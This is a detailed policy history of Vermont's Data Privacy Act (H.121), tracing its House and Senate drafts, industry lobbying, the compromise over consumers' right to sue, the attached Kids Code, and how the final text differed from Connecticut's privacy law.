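# Monique Priestley and the Vermont Data Privacy Act (H.121), 2023–2024

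## Background and the House bill, January 2023 to March 2024

H.121, the Vermont Data Privacy Act, would have limited what companies could collect about Vermont residents, banned the sale of sensitive data and let residents sue large companies and data brokers over some violations. The legislature passed it in May 2024, Governor Phil Scott vetoed it in June, and an attempt to override the veto failed in the Senate. Vermont enacted a weaker law, S.71, in June 2026.

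### Privacy law, one state at a time

Vermont legislators took up privacy because Congress had left most personal data unregulated. Federal statutes protect only particular kinds of records. HIPAA covers medical files held by hospitals and insurers, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers customer files at banks, and COPPA covers the data of children under 13. None of these laws covers what an online shop, a weather app or a carmaker learns about an adult customer, so each state decides whether to regulate it. California was the first to do so, in 2018. Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had followed by early 2023, according to *Vermont legislature proposes new consumer privacy legislation* (2023), a briefing from the law firm DRM. A year later the number of states was 14, according to *Vermont closer to passing 2nd-strongest privacy law in nation*, a release from the Vermont Public Interest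 Research Group (VPIRG), a consumer advocacy organization.

These laws share a vocabulary. A *controller* is the business or organization that decides why and how to process personal data, such as a supermarket that records every purchase on a loyalty card. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions, as a cloud company does when it stores the supermarket's records.

*Sensitive data* means the categories of data to which a law gives extra protection. One example is a phone's location log, which can show that its owner visited a fertility clinic. A committee draft of March 15, 2024 (Vermont Legislature, 2024) also listed Social Security numbers, immigration status, union membership, health and genetic data, fingerprints, a person's status as a crime victim, and any data collected from a known child.

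*Data minimization* is a legal limit on how much personal data a controller may collect or use. Under a substantive rule, the stricter kind, a company may collect only what its product needs, so the maker of a flashlight app could not collect users' contact lists. Under a procedural rule, the company may collect what it needs for any purpose it has disclosed, so mentioning marketing in the privacy notice may be enough to allow the same collection.

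A *private right of action* lets individuals, not only the attorney general, sue violators. If a gym sells a member's fingerprint scan without permission, the member can sue the gym. Without that right, the member can complain to the attorney general, whose office may not have time for the case.

### The Connecticut model

Most states that passed privacy laws after California based them on a bill that Washington State legislators debated from 2019 but never passed, rather than on California's law. Virginia enacted a version in 2021, and Colorado enacted another a few months later. State Senator James Maroney sponsored Connecticut's version, which became law in May 2022 and gave consumers more protection than Virginia's. Montana in 2023 and New Hampshire in early 2024 adopted laws closely modeled on Connecticut's.

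Under this model, residents can see, correct, delete and copy their data, and can opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and some automated profiling. Companies need consent to process sensitive data. Data minimization is procedural, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

Companies operating in many states like the model because they can use one set of definitions, one privacy notice and one routine for deletion requests across states, and because customers cannot sue. This preference extends to small differences in wording. BSA, a trade association of software companies, marked up the March 15 draft line by line. The draft treated data derived from a photograph as biometric if someone could reasonably use it to identify the person. BSA wanted to count only data that a company actually uses that way, noting in the margin that Connecticut and Delaware define the term that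 way. A photo-sorting feature could therefore need consent under the draft's definition but not under BSA's.

Critics of uniformity include Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that differing state laws can set off a race to the top because they give companies a reason to meet the strictest one. He cited state rules on data-breach notices as an example.

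### Marcotte, Priestley and the drafts

The lead sponsor of H.121 was Michael Marcotte of Coventry, a Republican who chaired the House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development. Miller (2024), in *Vermont's Data Privacy Act Passes, But May Face Hurdles*, names Marcotte as the lead sponsor. Monique Priestley, a first-term Democrat from Bradford, was a co-sponsor. Priestley sat on Marcotte's committee and on a national legislators' task force on AI, and became the bill's reporter, the member who presents a committee's recommendation on the House floor. Press accounts, including IAPP's, often call Priestley "the sponsor", which is imprecise but reflects that Priestley did much of the work. Priestley asked legislators in other states what they wished they had done differently, and kept a chart comparing each state's threshold for coverage with its population.

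Marcotte's original bill, of January 26, 2023, was much narrower than the one that passed. It amended an existing chapter of Vermont law on personal information. DataGuidance's *Vermont* lists its main parts as registration requirements for data brokers (businesses that sell or license data about people with whom they have no direct relationship), a duty to give notice of security breaches at brokers, rules on destroying old customer records, protection for biometric data, and some general requirements on collection and use. Vermont had already become the first state to regulate data brokers, in 2018, as VPIRG points out. Consumer Reports (2023), the product-testing and advocacy organization, wrote to Marcotte that March to offer support if the committee amended the bill, and praised a universal mechanism for opting out of tracking and data sales.

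The hearing list in the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to enhancing consumer privacy* traces how the bill's scope grew in committee. On March 29, 2023, Assistant Attorney General Sarah Aceves presented a draft from the office of Attorney General Charity Clark, and an official of California's privacy agency testified. Within two days, legislative counsel had a new 40-page draft that still amended the old chapter. In April the committee heard from bankers, credit unions, insurers, advertisers and the technology trade group TechNet. It met on the bill for the last time that year on June 20, without sending it to the floor.

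The committee returned to the bill on February 1, 2024, and the next day heard from Maroney, the senator behind Connecticut's act. Advocates, trade groups, a health insurer, Planned Parenthood and the attorney general testified over the rest of February, and the state's hospital association testified in mid-March. Counsel presented new drafts on February 27, March 13 and March 15. The last draft was 83 pages long and created a separate chapter titled the Vermont Data Privacy Act. Maroney testified again that afternoon. The committee approved the resulting bill 11–0.

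The Judiciary Committee took up the bill on March 20 and heard from the state's chief superior judge, and Priestley had the floor debate postponed by a day. On March 21 the House agreed to an amendment from Representative Joseph Andriano, a member of that committee, that reworded the right to sue. Priestley reported the bill on the floor that day, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *An act relating to enhancing consumer privacy and the age-appropriate design code*. The same morning, she went to introduce it to the Senate committee that would handle it next.

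On March 22 Marcotte demanded a roll call, and the House passed H.121 by 139 votes to 0, with ten members absent. Nine members explained their votes in the Vermont Legislature's *Journal of the House* (2024). They mentioned children, reproductive rights, medical privacy and fingerprints, and one wanted the state to protect neural data next. Representative Laura Sibilia of Dover credited "the work of the member from Bradford". None mentioned the right to sue, on which the bill's fate later depended. The unanimous vote is therefore good evidence that privacy was popular in every party, but not that every party had made up its mind about enforcement. That morning the House also received S.289, the Senate's Kids Code, a design code for online services that minors use. Legislators merged it into H.121 in May.

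### What the House passed

Much of the House text resembled Connecticut's privacy law. Under the version the Legislature printed for the floor, residents could find out whether a controller held data about them, see that data, correct it, delete it and take a copy elsewhere. They could also request a list of the third parties to which the controller had passed data. Controllers had 45 days to respond and could take 45 more for complex requests. Residents could opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and profiling used for fully automated decisions with serious consequences, and they could use a browser setting to send the opt-out.

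The bill required controllers to get consent before processing sensitive data. With consent, they could also sell it. The bill did not yet include the outright ban on such sales that The Record's *Vermont passes data privacy law allowing consumers to sue companies* reported in May. It did prohibit anyone from setting up a virtual boundary within 1,850 feet of a clinic or other health facility to track visitors or send them messages about their health data. Companies also had to write risk assessments before or during activities such as data sales and targeted advertising, and the attorney general could demand them in an investigation.

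The minimization rule was stricter than a plain disclosure rule but looser than its supporters sometimes made it sound. A controller could process data as far as was reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide the service for which it had collected them. That clause alone would have been a substantive limit, but a second clause allowed any other disclosed purpose "compatible with the context in which the personal data was collected", and a third allowed further disclosed purposes with the person's consent. The maker of the flashlight app would have had a hard time justifying a contact list under the second clause, but a shop could much more easily have justified mining its purchase records for a new line of business.

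The House bill departed from Connecticut's law on enforcement. A violation of any part of the act, or of the attorney general's rules under it, counted as an unfair and deceptive act under Vermont's consumer law. A consumer harmed by a violation could sue in Superior Court, but first had to notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the problem. The consumer could seek actual damages or $1,000, whichever was greater, along with an injunction, costs and attorney's fees, and punitive damages if the violation was intentional. Andriano's amendment rearranged this section but kept the notice requirement, the 60-day period and the choice between a fixed sum and actual damages.

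The House bill set a $1,000 floor for statutory damages. The harm from a leaked location log is real but hard to value in dollars, and few lawyers will take a case worth $40. The floor made small cases worth bringing, and a violation that harmed 3,000 residents could expose a company to $3 million before legal fees. The section on lawsuits did not distinguish between defendants by size. Any controller or processor under the act could be sued, including a local business as well as Meta, and industry's objections in the Senate began with that point. The attorney general had more discretion than a private plaintiff and could decide case by case whether to offer time to cure, based on factors such as the company's size, the number of violations and the sensitivity of the data.

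### The case for the bill

The most quotable argument for H.121 was its score from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. Early in 2024, EPIC and the consumer federation PIRG had published a report card on 14 state privacy laws. Nearly half got an F, and Connecticut's got a D. EPIC's *Vermont Data Privacy Act (H.121)* gave the House bill 68 out of 100, one point behind California's law, the strongest in the country. Both earned a B+.

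EPIC gave the bill credit for limits on collection, consent for sensitive data, the private right of action, civil rights language against online discrimination, protection for children and teenagers, and rulemaking power for the attorney general. It also credited a provision that would have let a resident use a single request to tell every data broker to stop selling their data and delete what they held. The score measures a statute's text against EPIC's preferred provisions. It does not measure how much less data companies collect in California than in Connecticut. EPIC also had a stake in the outcome, since its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, testified before Marcotte's committee twice that February. Its credit for "meaningful limits" on collection was generous, since the bill had a compatible-purpose clause. The ranking is more reliable than the score because the House bill clearly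 differed a great deal from the Connecticut model, particularly on enforcement.

Consumer Reports concentrated on two of those features, data minimization and the right to sue, and said after final passage in May that it had worked with lawmakers on both throughout the session. Its policy analyst Matt Schwartz, who testified before the House committee in February and March, told IAPP that states relying on the attorney general alone leave all enforcement to offices without the resources for it. This is the central argument for a private right of action, and it does not depend on any scorecard. A right to delete one's data is worth little if a company can ignore the request without expecting any enforcement.

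Within Vermont, VPIRG argued for the bill. Its consumer advocate, Zach Tomanelli, testified on the first day of hearings, in February 2023, and again a year later. In VPIRG's release on the House vote, he linked the trade in web searches, purchases and location check-ins to scams, identity theft, harassment and discrimination. He also tried to preempt concerns about small firms, arguing that the bill was not aimed at businesses that make an honest effort, because the cure period let them correct a mistake before anyone could sue.

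By April the bill was in the Senate, and Priestley wrote a commentary for the news site VTDigger to rally support. It begins with how little protection people have. Most American adults wrongly believe that a company with a privacy policy cannot share their data without permission. By one estimate, the automated auctions that place online ads expose the average American's data 747 times a day. A firm the Federal Trade Commission studied reported having 3,000 data segments on nearly every consumer in the country. Priestley added that Vermonters had no regulations to protect them. This was an overstatement because Vermont had a data broker law, though it mostly required brokers to register.

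The rest of the piece is about lobbying. Priestley wrote that the House had held two years of open hearings, but that once the Senate took up the bill, trade associations sent alerts to their members and a lobbyist approached vendors at a Vermont crafts and food market. Businesses were hearing that H.121 would stop them from contacting existing customers, measuring how their websites performed or collecting the data they needed to judge their advertising, and Priestley wrote that the bill would do none of these things.

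The text supports Priestley on measurement. The March 15 draft's definition of targeted advertising excluded measuring an advertisement's reach and performance, as well as advertisements based on a customer's activity on the company's own site. The House text also let companies use data internally to improve their products and repair errors. But a company that relied on one of the exemptions for internal use had to prove that it qualified, and under the House bill it might have to do so in a lawsuit brought by a customer. The commentary covers the bill's consumer rights, consent rules and duties for business, but does not mention the right to sue.

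## The Senate's changes and the compromise, March to May 2024

On March 27 the Senate referred H.121 to its Committee on Economic Development, Housing and General Affairs. By the time the committee voted on April 24, it had removed the right to sue and brought most of the text closer to Connecticut's law. The bill appeared on the Senate's calendar on April 25 and went to the Appropriations Committee that day. DataGuidance gives April 25 as the date of the Senate's second reading, but according to FastDemocracy the full Senate did not vote until May 8.

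### The drafts of April 10 and April 24

The committee narrowed the right to sue before removing it. Under the Vermont Legislature's April 10 draft, the right would begin in July 2026, and consumers would have to give a company 120 days to fix a violation, twice as long as in the House bill. They could sue only individually, not as a class, and only if the company had earned more than half of its gross revenue in the previous year from selling personal data. A typical data broker would have met that test. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, probably would not have, and neither would a supermarket that sold its loyalty-card records on the side.

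Two weeks later, the Vermont Legislature's April 24 draft removed the private right of action. It made the attorney general the only enforcer and ruled out private suits under the act "or any other law". The committee instead assigned a study to a state advisory council on AI. It added data privacy to the council's work, gave seats to a small-business representative and a privacy expert, and told the council to recommend by January 2025 how Vermont might implement a private right of action.

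| | House bill, March | Senate draft, April 10 | Senate draft, April 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with data on 6,500 residents, or on 3,250 if data sales bring in over 20% of revenue | Those with data on 25,000 residents, or on 15,000 if data sales bring in over half of revenue | Those with data on 25,000 residents, or on any number if data sales bring in over half of revenue |
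| Right to sue | Against any controller or processor | Against companies that live mainly on data sales | None |
| Main test for using data | Necessary for the service | For the service, with no necessity test | Necessary for a disclosed purpose |
| Risk assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Single opt-out from all data brokers | Yes | Yes | No |

The April 24 draft changed a few words of the data minimization rule. It tied processing to "a disclosed purpose" rather than to the service for which a company collected the data, as the House version had. This made the main test procedural, but a company would still have had to show that its use of the data matched customers' reasonable expectations, which would have given the attorney general some room to object.

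The committee also dropped the opt-out list for data brokers. Under the April 10 draft, the secretary of state would have maintained the list and brokers would have had to check it every 31 days. The committee also removed the requirement for risk assessments, including assessments of online services for minors. Connecticut's law, which the committee otherwise used as its model, requires assessments.

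Several of the new definitions match edits that BSA, the software trade association, had made to the House committee's draft in March. BSA had struck out a phrase that counted transfers "for a commercial purpose" as sales, and the April 24 draft omits it. In its notes on the March 15 draft, BSA had also asked for exclusive enforcement by the attorney general and a clause ruling out private suits under any other law. These matches do not prove that BSA wrote the Senate text, since BSA was asking for Connecticut's wording and a committee working from Connecticut's law would have arrived at the same wording. The committee also rejected some of BSA's requests. For example, BSA wanted companies to disclose only the categories of third parties that received data, but the committee kept the House version's right to a list of the third parties.

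The committee's version kept much of the House bill. Companies would still have needed consent to process sensitive data, could not have set up tracking boundaries around health facilities, and would have had to honor a browser's opt-out signal. The bill was now about as strong as Connecticut's privacy law, and its supporters and opponents disagreed about whether Vermont should settle for that.

### The case from business

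The committee voted unanimously, according to the Vermont Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Economic Development Passes Strong Data Privacy Bill*. The Chamber objected to the House bill mainly because it expected litigation to strain businesses and nonprofits of every size.

The Connected Commerce Council, which campaigns for small businesses that use digital tools, described how that might happen. A plaintiff's lawyer accuses a shop of collecting too much data and offers to settle for less than a defense would cost. The shop pays, whether or not it broke the law. The council said small firms had already faced this with patent claims and disability-access suits. A closer precedent was Illinois's biometric privacy law, which had led to a wave of suits. IAPP reported that Vermont's drafters wanted to avoid a similar wave.

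The fear was reasonable given the numbers in the House bill. A business with records on 6,500 Vermonters, the minimum for coverage under the main threshold, could in theory have faced $6.5 million in minimum damages for one faulty practice that harmed them all. The March 15 draft did not bar class actions. Supporters replied that a company had 60 days to fix the problem before anyone could sue. That would be enough time to correct a privacy notice or fulfill an ignored deletion request, but it would be less help to a company that had already passed customers' data to someone else and could not get it back.

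The second argument was compatibility with other states' laws. The Chamber praised the committee for making the bill work alongside other New England privacy laws, so that a regional retailer would not need to follow separate rules for Vermont. BSA made the same argument about laws nationwide. It counted 16 states with a similar standard for data minimization and pointed out that no state had attached a private right of action to the privacy duties in a comprehensive law. It also argued that attorneys general enforce such laws effectively and give companies consistent expectations, while private suits can make enforcement less consistent.

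Businesses also objected to the cost of complying. The Connected Commerce Council warned that risk assessments would require expensive lawyers and consultants. It also warned that ordinary sales records could count as sensitive data, because a purchase of Tylenol might reveal something about a customer's health and a purchase of hair products something about race. BSA similarly said that a text message reading "I have a headache" could count as health data. This criticism of the definitions was fair, and the compromise did not fully resolve it. After final passage, Alysa Hutnik, a privacy lawyer at Kelley Drye, asked IAPP whether a shop's records of diabetes supplies or pregnancy tests would now be health data.

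The council was also largely right that the House bill's definition of biometric data would force event venues to get permission before posting pictures of a crowd. The March 15 draft listed "depictions, images, descriptions, or recordings" as biometric data. The Senate committee fixed this by excluding photographs, recordings, and data generated from them, unless a company generated the data to identify someone.

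The council's claims about data minimization were much weaker. It said the House bill would stop a shop from telling existing customers about a sale, but the bill's clause on compatible purposes would very likely have allowed such a notice.

The best-known Vermont company in the debate was the Vermont Country Store, a retailer. Its chief executive, Jim Hall, told the House commerce committee that the House version would in effect slow down the economy, according to the Chamber, which gave no estimate of how much.

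### The hearing of April 26

Two days after the Senate committee's vote, Priestley and the rest of the House commerce committee held their own hearing, although the bill was no longer before them. They heard from five people who had worked on privacy bills in other states: Representative Maggie O'Neil of Maine, Delegate Sara Love of Maryland, former Representative Collin Walke of Oklahoma, Senator Whitney Westerfield of Kentucky and Senator Daniel Zolnikov of Montana. All five encouraged Vermont to pass a strong law and described heavy lobbying against their own bills, according to EPIC's *State Lawmakers Testify about Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing* (2024).

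O'Neil said companies in Maine had recruited well-known local businesses to speak for them. The outdoor retailer L.L. Bean became a leading opponent of O'Neil's bill, and legislators listened because people in Maine respect the company. Love said the warnings about small businesses had come late in Maryland, once lobbyists realized that a bill with data minimization would pass. She called the lobbying the hardest of her six years in office but thought it had backfired by making legislators more determined. Walke told the committee that one technology company had hired about 30 additional lobbyists to fight the Oklahoma bill. Westerfield said the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce had taken its information from members of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, a national industry group, and named AT&T and Amazon.

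The testimony is better evidence of how the opposition was organized than of whether it was wrong. Legislators from different regions and both parties described national groups working through local ones, and Vermont legislators could compare those accounts with what they were seeing in Montpelier. But these were sponsors describing their opponents, and an argument made late can still be sound. L.L. Bean may have had its own reasons to worry about a law on customer data.

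Westerfield, a Republican, also defended the right to sue on constitutional grounds. He said the federal and Kentucky constitutions provide courts so that people can seek redress for their grievances, and that a legislature works against that purpose when it keeps injured people out of court. This is a weak legal argument, because legislatures often leave the enforcement of a statute to a public official. But it was politically useful, because it presented private lawsuits as a traditional liberty when most people thought of them as a Democratic cause.

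It worked on Marcotte, the Republican chairman. He told Miller that he felt "re-energized" afterward, and said people tend to assume Republicans will oppose a private right of action. The House's negotiators therefore went into May with a chairman who was prepared to fight for people's right to sue.

### Priestley's account of the lobbying

Priestley published her own account on May 31, while the governor was deciding whether to sign the bill. *Big Tech Tried to Kill My State's Privacy Bill* (Priestley, 2024) describes a two-stage strategy. Industry groups first try to stop a strong bill by delaying it. If that fails, they persuade legislators to weaken its main provisions until little is left beyond the title. She wrote that Meta, Google and Amazon stay in the background while trade groups argue on their behalf. Lobbyists warned that H.121 would "break the internet" and that technology companies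 would stop doing business in Vermont.

This is one party's account, written to influence a pending decision, and some parts are better supported than others. The drafts confirm that the Senate committee removed or weakened the provisions that industry most disliked. BSA's edits and the Chamber's notice confirm that trade groups asked for those changes, though both did so under their own names. The companies also played some direct part. Priestley told Miller that she had met with many lobbyists in the statehouse, including some for Google and Amazon, to discuss exemptions and thresholds. She also said the pressure grew in the Senate, especially in the final week.

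In her most serious charge, Priestley wrote that large technology companies finance the Connected Commerce Council, and that the council had once padded its membership with small businesses that said they had never heard of it. The council's page on Vermont presents the group as a resource for small businesses and does not list its funders. If Priestley is right, legislators had reason to doubt that the council represented Vermont shopkeepers. They would still need to answer its specific objections, and the Senate committee had been right to act on the one about photographs.

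### The votes of May 8 to 10

The Senate Committee on Health and Welfare, chaired by Senator Virginia Lyons, had also been working on the bill's health provisions since late April. When the bill reached the floor on May 8, Lyons and Senators Gulick and Hardy offered a six-part amendment. Senator Sears asked for a separate roll call on the fourth part, which failed 13 to 16. Senator Kesha Ram Hinsdale, who was presenting the bill for the economic development committee, then had the first part voted on separately, and it failed 14 to 15. The Senate accepted the other four parts.

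One of the defeated parts would have given consumers a broader right to sue, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate advances Vermont Data Privacy Act to third reading* (2024), an AI-written summary of the debate. It was probably the fourth, because the parts of an amendment normally follow the order of the bill, where enforcement comes near the end, and because a roll call puts each senator's position on record. If so, the Senate's own version would have included the right to sue if two senators had changed sides. The Senate passed the bill that day with enforcement left to the attorney general.

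On May 9, Priestley and the ten other members of the House commerce committee responded with an amendment that restored a limited right to sue. Marcotte gave a speech telling colleagues that a vote against the bill would extinguish their constituents' rights. The House agreed by 139 votes to 3. This vote is better evidence of support for private lawsuits than the unanimous vote in March, because members now knew that enforcement was the main point of dispute, though they were still voting on a large package with one day left in the session. Marcotte told Miller he thought the day's events in the House had also helped change the Senate's course.

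On May 10 Ram Hinsdale proposed another amendment with Lyons and Senators Bray, Clarkson and Hashim. It delayed the right to sue until 2027 and adjusted the exemptions for health care organizations and utilities. Citizen Portal's *Vermont Senate concurs with House changes to H.121* (2024) reports that the Senate accepted the House's text with these changes on a voice vote. There is therefore no count of the senators who supported the compromise. The House then agreed. IAPP dates the final vote to May 11 and the legislative record to May 10, most likely because the last day's sitting ran past midnight.

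### The bargain over lawsuits

The two chambers had started the week with opposite positions on private suits, and they compromised by changing whom consumers could sue. Priestley took three possible definitions of a large company from the American Privacy Rights Act, a draft bill then before Congress, and offered them to business groups. She told IAPP that the groups could choose one or all of them, and that none should be a problem for anyone whose real concern was small business.

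The final text allowed suits against data brokers and large data holders, meaning companies that process the data of at least 100,000 Vermonters a year, about a sixth of the state's population. Priestley admitted that the number was "very arbitrary", but thought it high enough to keep small firms out of court. The definition also covered companies that the April 10 draft would have missed. For example, a social network with 100,000 Vermont users would qualify however it earned its money.

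The House made a similar compromise on which businesses the law would cover. It accepted the Senate's threshold of 25,000 residents for the first year, but lowered it in steps so that smaller businesses would come under the law later. Priestley had wanted the threshold to reach zero eventually, and said the gradual reduction had almost been cut.

In return, the Senate got a delayed right to sue that would expire after two years unless the legislature renewed it. Priestley called the sunset "scary" but said such provisions were standard in Vermont commerce bills. If the lawsuits proved less risky than critics feared, she expected legislators to extend the right or make it permanent. The arrangement let cautious senators support a trial period without committing the state permanently. It also gave companies a reason to keep lobbying, since they could try to block the renewal.

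The compromise addressed the concern about small firms better than the concern about compatibility with other states' laws. A national retailer or technology company would still have faced private suits in Vermont that it did not face under neighboring states' privacy laws. The choice of thresholds offered to business groups did not win their support, and several soon asked the governor to veto the bill.

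### How the Kids Code joined the bill

S.289, the Senate's design code for online services used by minors, had been in the House since March 22. Miller reports that legislators added it to H.121 during the final negotiations. The most likely point is the House amendment of May 9. The Vermont Legislature's copy of the Senate's proposal was still titled "An act relating to enhancing consumer privacy", with no mention of a design code. By May 10, the Senate was editing a definition in the code, according to Citizen Portal's *House concurs in Senate changes to consumer privacy bill H.121*.

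The two bills overlapped. The Senate committee's April draft already required companies to use reasonable care to avoid harming users they knew to be minors, and it restricted design features that kept minors online for longer. Combining the bills let legislators put most of the rules on minors' data in the privacy sections and use the code mainly for product design. The version of the code they attached was much narrower than those California and Maryland had passed, but it still gave opponents of H.121 a new argument about free speech, in addition to their earlier one about lawsuits.

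## What the final bill required, and how it differed from Connecticut's law

The final bill took most of its vocabulary from Connecticut and several of its strictest rules from elsewhere. Nearly all of its text comes from the House amendment of May 9, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.121* (2024). Many definitions, including the one for consent, match those in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Data Privacy and Security* (2026) almost word for word. According to *Peak Privacy*, an analysis of H.121 by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the bill's limit on data collection followed Maryland's new privacy law, and its rule against discrimination followed a failed federal bill.

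| | Connecticut's law in 2024 | H.121, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Those with data on 100,000 residents, or on 25,000 if data sales bring in over 25% of revenue | Those with data on 25,000 residents, or on 12,500 if data sales bring in over 25% of revenue; both figures fall by 2027 |
| Limit on collection | What the company's disclosed purposes require | What the requested product or service requires |
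| Sale of sensitive data | Legal with consent | Illegal |
| Meaning of "sale" | Exchange for money or something else of value | The same, plus exchange for a commercial purpose |
| Opt-out from targeted advertising | Covers tracking across unaffiliated sites | Also covers tracking across one company's different brands |
| Discrimination | Only what other laws prohibit | Also unequal treatment that no other law prohibits |
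| Lawsuits by consumers | None | Against data brokers and large data holders, for three violations |

### Who had to comply

The act would have taken effect in July 2025 for businesses above the thresholds in the table. The thresholds would then have fallen in stages until July 2027, when the act would have covered any business with data on 6,250 Vermonters, or on 3,125 if data sales brought in more than 20% of its revenue. People whose data a business processed only to complete a payment would not have counted toward these thresholds. A café with 30,000 card customers and no loyalty program could therefore have not been covered.

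The Future of Privacy Forum calls these the lowest thresholds of any state in proportion to population, but Maryland's threshold of 35,000 was lower, at about 0.6% of its population. Vermont had about 643,000 residents in 2020, so its starting figure of 25,000 was almost 4% of the population, while Connecticut's 100,000 was under 3%. Vermont's final figure of 6,250 would have been about 1%, stricter than Connecticut's.

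The rules on consumer health data and minors' data had no threshold. A two-person company whose therapy app had 400 Vermont users would have had to follow the health rules if it used their data to identify their health conditions. Connecticut's health rules also apply regardless of a company's size, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

Connecticut's law exempts nonprofits and colleges entirely. H.121 instead exempted particular cases, such as nonprofits that detect insurance fraud and data that victims' organizations hold about the people they help. The House amendment exempted medical records under HIPAA but not the hospitals that kept them, so a hospital would have had to follow the act for data about visitors to its website. The Senate's May 10 changes exempted organizations subject to HIPAA altogether and exempted public utilities until July 2026.

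### The limit on collection

According to Recording Law's *CTDPA Compliance Checklist*, Connecticut lets a company collect data that is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. H.121 limited collection to what was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer had requested.

Suppose the developer of a flashlight app discloses in its privacy notice that the app collects users' locations to show them local advertisements. Connecticut's minimization rule allows the collection because local advertising is a disclosed purpose and requires a location. The developer must also ask for consent because precise location is sensitive data, and most users will probably tap "allow".

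In Vermont, the data the developer could collect would have depended on what the user requested, which was light. A flashlight works without location data, so the app could not have collected it for advertising, even with notice and the user's consent, because the limit on collection had no exception for consent. The developer might have argued that the product was a flashlight with local offers, but that would have been hard to defend for an app that people download for the light. A similar argument would have been easier to make for a shopping app with dozens of features.

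The bill was much less strict about what companies did with data after collecting it. They could have processed it for any purpose in their privacy notice, for compatible purposes, and, with consent, for other purposes. A weather app, for example, could have collected a user's location because it needs one to provide a local forecast. It could then have used the same location to choose advertisements if it disclosed this and the user consented to the processing of sensitive data, so the collection limit would have changed little for the app.

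EPIC and Consumer Reports accepted a similar division in EPIC's *State Data Privacy Act* (2024), the model bill they published that September. It revised Connecticut's law to tie data collection to the product a consumer requested, but let companies use properly collected data for most forms of advertising. The two groups argued that a disclosure rule leaves existing practices in place because companies can describe them in privacy policies that few people read.

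This criticism is largely right, though Connecticut's attorney general can still enforce parts of the state's law. Recording Law reports that the office later took action against TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace, because its privacy notice was hard to read and its tools for exercising data rights did not work. The complaint did not address how much data the company collected.

Like Connecticut's law, H.121 also had exceptions for internal research and security. The flashlight developer could have collected crash reports to repair a bug, and an online shop could have kept login records to detect stolen accounts. But "internal research" to develop or improve products is a broad category, and a company that wanted more data would probably have relied on that exception first.

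Maryland's law has the same basic limit on collection but is stricter about sensitive data, which a company may process only when strictly necessary. H.121 required consent instead. Under H.121, a period-tracking app could have used a customer's cycle data to choose advertisements if the customer agreed, but that agreement would not have been enough in Maryland.

### Sensitive data and the meaning of "sale"

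H.121 would have banned the sale of all sensitive data, even with the customer's consent, while Connecticut allows the sale of consumer health data if the customer consents. The ban would have protected people who tap "agree" without reading, but it would also have overridden the few who would knowingly agree to the sale of their data.

Vermont's list of sensitive data was also longer than Connecticut's. It added government identification numbers, union membership and financial account details, and it covered data from any known minor, not only children under 13. It also included data that revealed a health condition, even if the company never used the data to identify one. This partly resolved Alysa Hutnik's question about a shop's records of diabetes supplies or pregnancy tests. The shop would very likely have needed consent to keep such records in a customer's profile and could not have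 sold them. Connecticut also treats data revealing a health condition as sensitive, so the ban on selling the records would have been the larger change.

The definition of a sale made the ban broader. H.121 restored the phrase "for a commercial purpose", which the Senate committee had removed in April. Suppose a fertility app gives its users' details to a chain of clinics for a joint promotion, and the clinics pay nothing. In Connecticut, the app's owner could argue that it sold nothing because it received nothing of value. That argument would have failed under Vermont's bill, because the exchange was meant to persuade people to buy a service. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this the broadest definition of a sale in any state privacy law up to that point, and thinks it may have made Vermont's ban stricter than Maryland's.

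Some transfers did not count as sales. For example, a customer could still have told the fertility app to send records to a doctor, and the app could have given data to a cloud company that stored it for the app. A business that merged with another could have transferred its customer records to the new owner, as it could in Connecticut.

The supermarket with a loyalty card could still have offered members lower prices. It could have passed their data to another company as part of the program only if it could show that the transfer was necessary to provide a benefit, such as a discount at a partner's gas station, or if it disclosed the transfer and got the member's consent. Even with consent, it could not have sold records of purchases that revealed an illness.

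### Discrimination, advertising and product design

H.121 prohibited processing personal data in ways that violated existing laws against discrimination. It also prohibited using personal data to discriminate, or to deny people equal enjoyment of goods or services, because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion. If a retailer's software had inferred customers' religion from their purchases and withheld discount codes from members of one faith, the attorney general could have challenged this without showing that it violated another statute. The bill made exceptions for private clubs, for companies testing their own systems for bias and for efforts to diversify a pool of applicants or customers.

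Like Connecticut's law, the bill let people opt out of targeted advertising, but it defined the term more broadly. Connecticut's definition covers advertising based on a person's activity across unaffiliated websites and apps. It excludes an advertisement on Facebook based on Instagram activity, because Meta owns both. Vermont's definition would have included that advertisement, because it covered activity on any "distinctly branded" site or app other than the one the person was using.

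Hutnik told IAPP that the opt-out might not have applied if a company used pseudonymous data, which identifies a customer by a code and keeps the name separately. Large companies already store much of their advertising data in this form, so the broader definition might have had less effect than it appeared to.

The right to opt out of profiling was the same in the Vermont bill and Connecticut's law, and covered only "solely automated decisions". CCIA, a technology trade association, describes the same limit in its *Connecticut Privacy Act Summary* (2023). For example, rental applicants could have opted out of profiling if a landlord's software rejected applications on its own, but probably not if an employee reviewed each recommendation before rejecting anyone.

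The Kids Code applied to businesses that bought, sold, shared or received for commercial purposes the data of at least half their consumers. They would have owed minors a minimum duty of care and could not have used dark patterns, interface designs that undermine a user's ability to choose. The code also prohibited features such as endless scroll and autoplay when they encouraged compulsive use by minors. Businesses did not have to check identity documents but were expected to estimate users' ages. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that this could involve collecting more data. The forum also noted that the code did not tie its ban on dark patterns to any specific harm, which left the ban open to a broad reading. The privacy sections separately required companies to avoid a heightened risk of harm to minors, including the "unintended disclosure" of their data. Most of those sections followed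 Connecticut's protections for minors, which took effect in October 2024, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *2025 CTDPA Enforcement Report* (2026).

### The right to sue

H.121 would have let consumers sue data brokers and large data holders from January 1, 2027, but for only three violations: processing sensitive data without consent, selling sensitive data, and breaking the confidentiality rules for consumer health data. Those rules covered staff and contractors' access to health data and companies' use of virtual boundaries to track visitors to health facilities.

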